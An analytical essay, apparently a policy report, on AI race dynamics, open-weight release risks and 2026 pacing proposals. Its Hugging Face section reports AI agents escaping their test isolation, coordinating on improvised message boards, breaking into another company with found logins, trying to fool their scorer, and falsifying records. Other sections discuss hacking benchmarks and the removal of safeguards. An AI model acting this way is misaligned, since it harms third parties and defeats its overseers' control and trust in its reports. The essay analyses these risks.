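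Open-weight models also make customers less dependent on one supplier. When the US government barred foreigners from using Fable 5, everyone who had built a product on it lost access for almost three weeks. Nobody could have cut off their use of K3 in the same way. A hospital in Brazil or a ministry in Kenya may choose an open-weight model mainly because it can't be recalled, though this is usually an argument against openness.

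Outside researchers can use published weights to examine the calculations inside a model, check the developer's claims about it and test what happens when someone removes the safeguards, none of which they can do through a chat window. But most developers that publish weights do not publish the training data. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, warned in Scientific American that "we might not know what's in there".

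Open-weight models also help defenders. A bank can use one to look for flaws in its own software without sending the code to another company. A group with a small budget can also adapt an open-weight model to a language that large developers neglect.

The argument about power is the most important and the hardest to judge. If a few companies own the only capable models, they decide who may use them and for what. Open weights weaken that control but don't distribute it equally. 张 argues that the companies supplying computing infrastructure benefit most, since so few people can run K3 themselves. Even so, thousands of organizations can afford to rent 32 chips, while only a handful can train a frontier model.

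### The case against

A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights, so before publishing them it has to judge their danger correctly, allowing for everything that people will later learn to do with them.

Moonshot's own models show how hard this is. A British test found K3 far behind frontier models in hacking, according to The Decoder. In Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved only a third of the tasks, but three months later K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training on top. The weights Moonshot published in July therefore already provided most of what was needed for a far better hacking model.

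Few outsiders could have repeated that training, which took a lot of computing power and Moonshot's expertise, but some could have tried. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers assess the most dangerous abilities a well-resourced group could get out of the weights, and that they set a lower threshold for calling an ability dangerous if they intend to publish. Under their scheme, a developer would publish low-risk models in full, restrict or stage the release of riskier ones, and hold back any that crossed a red line.

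Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences, because nobody can recover information the model was never trained on. But someone can still supply the missing information later, for example by connecting the model to a search tool.

Moonshot did this with K3.1 Pro, removing material related to cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test for versions with and without it:

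| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts made a real difference, but a much smaller one than the extra training had made in the other direction.

### Marginal risk

Moonshot explained that it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models could do. By its own figures it succeeded, because DeepSeek's open model was still better at hacking. This is an argument from marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to existing dangers. The *International AI Safety Report* describes broad agreement by 2025 that people should judge open models this way.

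Kapoor and colleagues proposed a test for marginal risk, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps. Here they are, applied to Epoch AI's finding that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's published repairs into exploits:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | Criminals exploit a flaw after Mozilla publishes the repair but before users receive it |
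| Estimate the risk without open models | Skilled hackers could already do this by hand |
| Examine existing defences | Mozilla keeps detailed bug reports private and updates its users |
| Find evidence of added risk | GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each |
| Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against | Mozilla could deliver repairs sooner after publishing them |
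| State the uncertainties | The test involved one browser and did not measure how many criminals would try |

How much GLM-5.3 adds to the risk of misuse depends heavily on what it is compared with. It adds a lot compared with a closed model that has good safeguards, but less compared with the previous open model with its safeguards removed. Kapoor and colleagues found that writers on misuse often disagreed because they examined different steps and made different assumptions.

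The test also lets risk accumulate when developers apply it one release at a time. Suppose it allows each new model to be up to 5 percent more dangerous than the worst one already available. After ten releases, the worst model could be 63 percent more dangerous than the worst one at the start, although no single release added more than 5 percent. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the accumulated risk. Otherwise, each company can justify its own release by pointing to its rival's last one.

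In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues thought the research was too weak to show how much open models added to the danger of cyberattacks or biological weapons. The evidence on hacking is now much better, and the results for GLM-5.3 make it hard to argue that the added risk is negligible.

There is less evidence on biology. Before releasing its open-weight models in 2025, OpenAI tested them by training them for biological and cyber misuse. They still did worse than its closed model o3, and they added at most a little to what other open models could do in biology. These results were a reasonable basis for releasing those models, but we can infer little from them about the much stronger models of late 2026. Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with what is already available. Mistakes could also do more harm in biology, because protecting a population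 from a new disease takes far longer than updating a browser.

### Battleships for Brazil, Argentina and Chile

After Britain built Dreadnought, it faced a similar question about who should have its most advanced weapons. Its shipyards sold these weapons to foreign governments. Much of the Admiralty approved, because foreign orders paid for extra shipbuilding capacity that Britain could use in a war.

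Brazil ordered three smaller battleships from the British company Armstrong Whitworth in 1906. Dreadnought made them obsolete before they were finished, so in February 1907 Brazil ordered three dreadnoughts instead. *The ‘Loose Dreadnoughts’* (Erhart, 2019) notes that Brazil had neither the shipyards nor the technology to build such ships. Yet it was the third country to have them under construction, after Britain and the United States. Its first, Minas Geraes, was ready in January 1910, only three months after Germany's Nassau.

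Argentina and Chile had ended a naval race of their own in 1902, when each promised not to acquire more warships for five years without giving the other 18 months' notice. Brazil was not a party, and its order for dreadnoughts gave Argentina a reason to leave the agreement. In 1908 the Argentine foreign minister planned to demand one of the ships and threaten an invasion if Brazil refused, but he resigned after the plan leaked.

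Argentina then ordered dreadnoughts of its own, and Chile followed because it feared Argentina. Erhart compares the sequence to falling dominoes.

| | Dreadnoughts ordered | Built in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 3 in 1907 | Britain | Received two in 1910; sold the third to the Ottoman Empire in 1913 |
| Argentina | 2 in 1910 | United States | Received both by early 1915 |
| Chile | 2 in 1911 | Britain | Lost both to Britain during the First World War; bought one back in 1920 |

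The buyers got less than they had hoped. Brazil also had to buy a huge floating dock, since its existing ones were too small. In November 1910 the crews of both its dreadnoughts mutinied in the harbour of Rio de Janeiro and demanded an end to flogging. Congress agreed within days. The navy then disabled the ships' guns, and by 1912 the ships were rusting. None of the three countries used its dreadnoughts against a foreign enemy.

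Some of this resembles open release. The supplier had commercial reasons to spread its technology, countries outside the original rivalry acquired it, and an agreement between two rivals broke down after a third country made a purchase. The buyers also needed equipment and trained people to use what they had bought, as does anyone who downloads K3.

But Armstrong Whitworth sold to governments it knew and took years to build each ship, so its customers' neighbours had time to respond. Moonshot does not know who has K3, which everyone could download on the same day. Britain could also keep a ship from its buyer until it left the yard, as it did in 1914 when it took over a Chilean dreadnought and the one that Brazil had sold to the Ottomans.

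Battleships also lost their importance as soon as other countries built better ones, and the South American ships were outclassed within a few years. An old AI model can remain dangerous for longer, because a criminal doesn't need the best model to break into a computer that nobody has updated. A model's weights also help developers build the next one, whereas owning Minas Geraes did not help Brazil build another battleship.

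Open release removes one cause of the South American race. Brazil's neighbours were afraid because Brazil had a weapon they lacked, and matching it took them years and a great deal of money. If Brazil had published a dreadnought that anyone could copy, Argentina could have had one the same week and hoped that it would deter Brazil from using its own. But a hospital that downloads GLM-5.3 cannot use it to deter a criminal who has downloaded it too.

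## The Hugging Face incident: racing with a system that can escape its maker's control

A threat of retaliation can only deter someone who is deciding whether to attack. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face, although nobody at OpenAI had decided to attack it. Agents are AI models that use software tools to work through long tasks on their own. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and some of them escaped the test. The company disclosed the break-in on 21 July and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026).

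### What the agents did

The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI working on it.

In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be used to break in. Agents given these tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them used a message board that one agent had set up. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

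| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4–6 | Agents overload one of OpenAI's internal systems; OpenAI pauses some tests, closes a security gap and wipes an earlier message board |
| 7 | OpenAI restarts the tests |
| 8 | Agents set up a new message board |
| 10 | An agent finds working logins for Hugging Face |
| 11 | Hundreds of agents join the attack |
| 12 | Agents have reached private databases and code; many of them suddenly stop, for unknown reasons |
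| 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the rest |

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the proof for any task. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for getting the proof in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for records of other test runs, which might show how the scorer worked and how to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not using any such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

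OpenAI said its models had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune adds that the agents may not have considered their work cheating. METR's evidence contradicts that, because the agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. More than 90 percent of those already active on the message board joined anyway, largely to help the others. A reader on the online forum LessWrong pointed out that one agent recognized the activity as malicious and refused to take part.

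This is an example of misalignment, meaning that an AI model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The agents were pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them, not acting out of hostility toward Hugging Face, but they broke OpenAI's rule about how to reach that goal.

METR's evidence covers only 7 to 13 July, although the attacking agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems afterwards. OpenAI chose those dates and could remove confidential details from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where noted. The three people reviewing the material had far too much to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents that made mistakes and tended to accept the attackers' view of events. These AI agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 percent of the attackers. The attackers had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the records.

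Despite this, the counts of agents and messages are probably about right. The account of motives is less certain, and if it is biased, it probably makes the agents look better than they were. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer, but an assistant that sides with the attackers could easily have missed cases where they did.

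### Why a rival's copy gives no protection

If another developer had owned the same agents, OpenAI would have had no more reason to keep its own inside the test, since it was already trying to. A threat might make a government reconsider an order, but nobody at OpenAI had given one. It is also hard to see what would have deterred the agents. Some agreed to experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

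A second copy would mostly have added a second set of agents that might escape. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) points to a similar danger with biological weapons. A Soviet weapons laboratory caused an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, and an American stockpile of anthrax could not have prevented it.

A rival that copies an ability may also copy the fault that comes with it. METR notes that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards. The main system in the attack was a research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. Persistence helps an agent finish long tasks, but it probably also makes the agent more likely to look for a way around a rule when a task is impossible. A developer that builds equally persistent agents should therefore expect some of the same danger.

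METR's report cannot show whether competition made OpenAI less careful, because METR did not examine the company's safeguards or its reasons for restarting the tests so soon after the earlier trouble. The general argument that competition makes companies less careful is older than any of these companies' agents.

### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

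A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much each side dislikes the other's victory. A team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Now take two teams that know each other's capability, and let the leader be ahead by *D* (the paper writes Δ). Suppose the leader chooses safety level *s*. The trailing team can accept defeat, in which case the leader's AI works with probability *s* and gives it 1 − *e*:

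value of accepting defeat = *s*(1 − *e*)

Or it can cut its own precautions until its score is just higher than the leader's. To make up for being behind by *D*, it has to go slightly below a safety level of *s* − *D*. It then wins, and its AI works with about that probability:

value of cutting corners = *s* − *D*

Cutting corners is the better choice if *s* − *D* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader therefore cannot go above *D*/*e* without giving its rival a reason to undercut it. It has no reason to go lower either, since that would only make a disaster more likely. So the winner's safety level is

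*s* = *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1.

With *D* = 0.4 and *e* = 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The trailing team then gets 0.1 whether it accepts defeat (0.5 × 0.2) or cuts corners (0.5 − 0.4), so it gains nothing from undercutting. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the trailing team would cut corners, because doing so would get it about 0.2, compared with 0.12 for accepting defeat.

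| | Lead *D* | Enmity *e* | Winner's safety *s* | Chance of disaster | Value to leader | Value to trailing team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The rival halves the gap | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Enmity then halves | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A trailing team that catches up halfway makes things worse for itself as well as for the leader, because it still loses, but to a more reckless winner. It would benefit only by overtaking the leader. A team that turned a deficit of 0.4 into a lead of 0.4 would raise its expected value from 0.1 to 0.5, but on the way it would pass through a tie, where the formula gives a safety level of zero and certain disaster.

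This is nearly the opposite of the lesson from Gloire and Warrior. When Britain matched the French ironclad, neither ship became more likely to cause an accident that would destroy all of Europe's shipping. Armstrong and colleagues' result applies to technologies whose failures hurt everyone, where a rival that catches up can be dangerous even if it has no hostile plans.

In the model, however, capability is fixed from the start and teams choose only their level of safety, so they cannot choose whether to copy each other. The results cover how a smaller gap between teams affects their precautions, but not what a developer might do with the money and knowledge it gains by catching up.

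### What the teams know about each other

In the same paper, Armstrong and colleagues reach a surprising result by comparing three levels of information: teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. The table applies their formulas to two teams whose capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and a maximum.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster: enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | Chance of disaster: enmity 0.8, maximum capability 1 |
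|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 38% |
| Only their own | 33% | 63% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 59% |

In both columns, the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team in that position cannot tell whether cutting corners would win the race or only spoil a win it would have had anyway. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races, whereas when teams know only their own, it comes from weak teams, which can win only if their rivals are weak too.

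More teams usually mean more danger. In the right-hand column, five teams that knew nothing would have a 75 percent chance of disaster, twice the chance for two teams. But if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams can make the race safer, because a weak team is then less likely to win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, finds in a model that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Distillation and open release could both have this effect if they let more companies compete at the frontier.

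Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so a higher score only makes victory more likely. They call a race decisive if a small advantage nearly guarantees victory. In a less decisive race, teams gain less by cutting corners, so they have more reason to be careful. As luck disappears, their result becomes the same *D*/*e* as before.

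Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates were much better. The United States was then spending heavily to win, and Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that it gave safety less weight.

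Luck also changes the result about information. In the paper's main example, it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities than to keep them secret, unless the race is highly decisive. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Sputnik, also launched in 1957, is the paper's example of the opposite danger, in which knowing a rival's capabilities speeds up the race. The Soviet lead was public and small, and the United States rushed to launch its own satellite within four months.

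These stories show that both effects are possible, but they cannot show which is more common, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate the model. It is also unclear how decisive the competition between AI developers is. Only their public models are easy to compare. The persistent model that led the attack on Hugging Face was unreleased, so rivals may have known very little about it.

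### Trailing rivals and partial safety

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the trailing team never wins when capabilities are known, so its recklessness matters only as a threat. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), both sides learn as they go, and in each period either side can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better.

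A trailing rival can then be more dangerous than one that has caught up. If it is hostile and only moderately far behind, it may gamble on a version of the system that it barely understands, because this is its only chance of winning. If it caught up, it could compete with a safer version. A rival that is far behind or not very hostile waits instead, and the danger rises if it closes the gap. The leader may also act early, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster.

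Matching can therefore sometimes reduce the danger, which is an exception to the *D*/*e* result. The exception holds only if the trailing side can do serious damage by itself. That is a reasonable assumption about AI agents, because OpenAI's caused harm in a test, before anyone had won the race. But a developer a few months behind need not gamble if it can expect to catch up by ordinary means, and the short replication lags of 2026 suggest that several can.

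*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the idea that being behind is dangerous. The experiment used a highly simplified game, so it is better evidence about how players react to losing than about what a company's board would do.

Stafford and colleagues also find that a safety advance can increase the danger. Suppose the most powerful version of a technology has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, and both sides use a weaker version with a 5 percent chance. If researchers cut the 30 percent to 15, both sides may decide that the powerful version is now safe enough to use, and each use becomes three times as dangerous. A large enough improvement would make everyone safer, as would any improvement if both sides were already using the powerful version. Reducing enmity between the sides, by contrast, never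 increases the danger in their model.

This is a reason to be careful with partly solved safety problems. If OpenAI had slightly improved its agents' isolation and then given them more freedom, the change could have done more harm than good. But the argument also depends on developers otherwise holding back, and in 2026 they were already running powerful agents in large numbers.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes an alternative to matching, in which the trailing side agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. For the deal to last, each side must keep preferring it to the race. This resembles the bargain behind the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons get help with peaceful nuclear technology.

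Emery-Xu and colleagues relax another assumption, that only the winner's precautions count. When the loser can also cause a disaster, both sides take fewer precautions. Each side's precautions still slow it down, but they protect it less because the other side may cause a disaster anyway. The Hugging Face incident fits this version better than the original, because a test could have gone wrong at any developer, whether or not that developer was ahead.

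### One prize, one disaster and no countermeasures

The AI business so far has been little like a race for a single prize. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models, and companies that fall behind for a few months keep their customers or win them back. If losing does a company little harm, enmity is low and the formula predicts much better outcomes. With a lead of 0.4, the winner is completely safe as long as *e* is 0.4 or less.

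But competitors act on what they believe. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". A government or company that takes this literally will behave as though there were one prize, even if there turns out to be more than one. A single prize would also become more realistic if a future system gave its owner a lead that nobody could close.

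*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that earn profits continuously instead of competing for a single prize. They can speed up, pause and start again, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of what safety research can handle, there is some risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The only equilibrium is for both firms to race if the risk is low, and for both to hold back if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

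So a frightening enough danger can restrain selfish companies without any government. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, a catastrophe harms every player equally, whoever causes it. The harm therefore cancels out when a player compares deploying now with waiting, and making it ten times worse would not change the player's choice.

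The two papers disagree mainly about whether one side's restraint makes a disaster less likely. If a developer thinks its rival will deploy the dangerous system anyway, its own restraint protects nobody, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its choice. If its restraint does lower the risk, a bigger disaster gives it more reason to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium. Fudenberg and Koh's account seems closer to the present situation, since a developer that runs fewer dangerous agents reduces the number that can escape. It would fit less well if many companies had equally dangerous systems.

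Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint is harder to maintain when firms can develop in secret, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. But they assume that a hidden system becomes risky only once the firm deploys it. That assumption fails for OpenAI's persistent model, which broke into another company's computers without ever going on sale.

In all these models, the first disaster ends the game. The attack on Hugging Face was serious, but people could recover and learn from it. One of the investigators, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, says it was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". Warnings can make developers more careful, as OpenAI's later pauses suggest, but a model that ends at the first disaster can't include this effect. The 50 and 75 percent figures are therefore useless as forecasts, though they do show whether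 the danger rises or falls when the gap or the enmity changes.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams also cannot protect themselves from someone else's disaster. Hugging Face could, and it had cut the agents off by 13 July. A site with better defences might have stopped them sooner. Countering therefore has an advantage over matching here, because a good defence works against an agent whether or not anyone meant the agent to attack. But Hugging Face cut the agents off only after they had reached private data, and most of them had already stopped for some other reason. We do not know how well it would have coped if they had kept going.

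Finally, the teams in these models know how safe they are, but OpenAI mistakenly thought it had isolated its agents. A developer that makes this mistake can take much greater risks than it would knowingly choose, with or without a rival.

### Whether a lone leader would be safer

The *D*/*e* formula seems to favor a big lead. With enmity at 0.8, a team ahead by 0.8 or more can choose complete safety, and so could a team with no rivals. A developer might use this to justify racing now to be careful later, and a government might use it to justify holding everyone else back.

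The formula gives this answer because it assumes that a team with nothing to fear from rivals wants perfect safety, which may not be true in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Even when the firms are holding back, a leader may go somewhat beyond what safety research can handle before it pauses, because a more capable system immediately brings in more profit. The leader considers the risk to its own profits but ignores the harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier if firms counted that harm too.

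A lone leader can also misjudge the danger, and it has no competitor that might notice the mistake. The fault that let OpenAI's agents talk to one another was inside OpenAI. If every rival had shut down in June, the same agents, given the same impossible tasks, would probably still have attacked Hugging Face in July.

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, did not become more careful when it was far ahead of everyone else. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but some physicists were still uneasy at the first test in July 1945. The project's scientists had hurried because they feared a German bomb. Yet Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing Daniel Ellsberg, note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the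 war, though the United States had other reasons to hurry because it was still fighting Japan.

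## The 2026 attempts to slow AI development together

According to Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), most AI developers would rather catch up on safety before going any faster. But a developer that waits while its rivals carry on may only fall behind. In 2026 several companies and governments looked for ways to slow down together, or at least to check on one another.

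### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The biggest developers publish policies on what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes three early policies, each setting conditions for halting development if the company's safeguards were not good enough. Later versions take rivals into account. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a 2023 promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

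The companies revise these policies often, and OpenAI announced another rewrite in August 2026, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Policy | What it permits | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Weaker safeguards against a danger if a rival has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones | OpenAI must confirm the release, judge that the change adds little to the overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the rival |
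| Anthropic, February 2026 | Continued development while others are level or ahead | Anthropic promises a delay if it leads the race and its leaders see a significant risk of catastrophe |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Not adopting some of its own recommended safeguards if other developers do not adopt similar ones | None specified |

Anthropic has argued that one company pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" and little else. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes this remark at second hand. The argument from marginal risk also supports such clauses, since a model that refuses to help criminals prevents little harm if a rival's model already helps them.

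That argument works for misuse but not for agents that escape, as OpenAI's did in July, because a company's escaped agents don't become less dangerous when a rival's escape too.

The obvious objection to these clauses is that they let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits this effect. If two companies both made that promise, the stricter one could lower its safeguards almost to the other's level, but the other could not then lower its own. A third company that had made no such promise could still lead both to weaken their safeguards. Each company also decides for itself whether a rival's conduct justifies weakening its safeguards, while competing with that rival for customers.

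### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a large group of agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

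IFP, an American think tank, finds evidence that AI research is moving quickly towards full automation, but is much less sure how much this would speed up AI development or how dangerous that would be. It still favours some preparation.

Amodei's remedy is pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Now he believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

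1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to examine how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

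Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, regardless of what its rivals did. The other two steps need more than one company, and nobody has settled what they would limit. Leicht asks whether a developer subject to pacing would have to observe a capability threshold, a limit on computing power, or a limit on the share of its resources spent on new systems rather than current ones. Each would restrain different companies. A limit on computing power, for example, would have little effect on a developer that had just found a more efficient way to train its models.

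### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei also said that the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party (as quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If the companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead.

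Suppose Chinese developers reach each level of capability six months after American ones. At full speed, the Americans would reach a certain level in January 2027 and the Chinese in July.

| American delay | Americans arrive | Chinese arrive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | January | July | Americans first by 6 months |
| 4 months | May | July | Americans first by 2 months |
| 6 months | July | July | Tie |
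| 9 months | October | July | Chinese first by 3 months |

Under Amodei's rule, the Americans can delay their models by at most six months in total. If they use four months on one model, they have two left for all later models unless their lead grows again.

The real lead is hard to measure, but estimates from late 2026 put it at about three months overall and six to seven months for hacking, far less than the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

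He therefore wants a bigger lead. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, to stop smuggling, and to crack down on unauthorized distillation. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that these measures would widen the American lead significantly over three to five years. In the example, if the measures held Chinese developers back by another six months, the Americans could take twelve months.

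The table also assumes that Chinese developers progress at the same speed whatever the Americans do, which is doubtful, since they learn from American models and research. *America First*, a commentator's newsletter, suggests that pacing American companies would probably slow open models elsewhere as well, though it calls this speculation. If a share *f* of every American delay also delayed the Chinese, the longest delay that kept the Americans from falling behind would be

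longest delay = lead ÷ (1 − *f*)

With a lead of six months and *f* = 0.5, this comes to twelve months. The Americans would arrive in January 2028, at the same time as the Chinese, who would have been delayed by six months. So the leader can slow down for longer when the follower depends on copying. Stopping distillation could widen the American lead but would also make Chinese progress depend less on American progress, so its effect on the total is unclear.

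Amodei's rule resembles the companies' own clauses but applies to countries. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the rule implies that the rival thinks defeat is as bad as a disaster, in which case the leader can slow by its lead but no more. A rival that minded defeat less would rather lose than win recklessly, so the leader could take longer.

### Whether a Chinese lead would be a disaster

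Amodei expects Chinese projects either to take the safety risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", or to avoid them and dominate the democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. The debate teacher Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the rest of the argument "more asserted than demonstrated". He argues that a country can lead in hacking and trail in robots, factories or energy, and that drones also require minerals, manufacturing and trained units. In his view, the important question is whether one side gains an ability that the other cannot counter, and for how long.

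Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself, warning that AI may escape human control when he writes about safety but assuming that the same AI will obey the Chinese state when he writes about China. Amodei could reply that he covers both possibilities, since he says the Chinese projects would be dangerous whether or not they avoided the safety risks. That answers the charge of contradiction but not the charge about missing steps.

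Shultz objects that American companies are not carefully preventing the risks. OpenAI had just admitted to six more cases of worrying behaviour by its models. Amodei's low opinion of Chinese safety work also needs better evidence. Z.ai helped write a framework on the dangers of open weights, although its GLM-5.3 had weak safeguards, and Moonshot cut hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training.

Bauschard's most serious point is that the American lead might provoke China. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were about to build AI that could do everything humans can, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American programme first. Germany's generals reasoned this way about Russia in 1914. A lead that gives American companies time to be careful could therefore prompt China to hurry, or to take steps like these. Bauschard does not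 show that China's leaders think this way, but the plan aims to widen the lead, so it needs to address the possibility.

Other critics think Amodei would slow down too much. *AI* (2026), published by the conservative American outlet The Patriot Post, quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who warned in August that delaying American models "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership. Leavy (2026) takes a similar view in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. But if a one-month delay matters that much, the American lead is already too small to protect anyone for long.

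### What the companies did

OpenAI had begun to slow down before Amodei's essay came out. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. On 20 September it stopped a longer list of activities, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Until 1 October it trained and tested none of its most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, the strongest models continually test the barriers around them, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

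These pauses lasted about 25 days in total, roughly a quarter of the three-month gap between closed and open models. They show that a leading developer can stop briefly without waiting for its rivals. But OpenAI was reacting to trouble it already had, rather than agreeing in advance to go slower. It also kept selling, and on 29 September, during the second pause, it presented products meant to make AI more persistent and independent (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

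Rivals quickly matched Anthropic's promise about evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a great idea and promised that "we will do the same" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis followed, according to The Patriot Post. By November, Anthropic's evaluators had started work.

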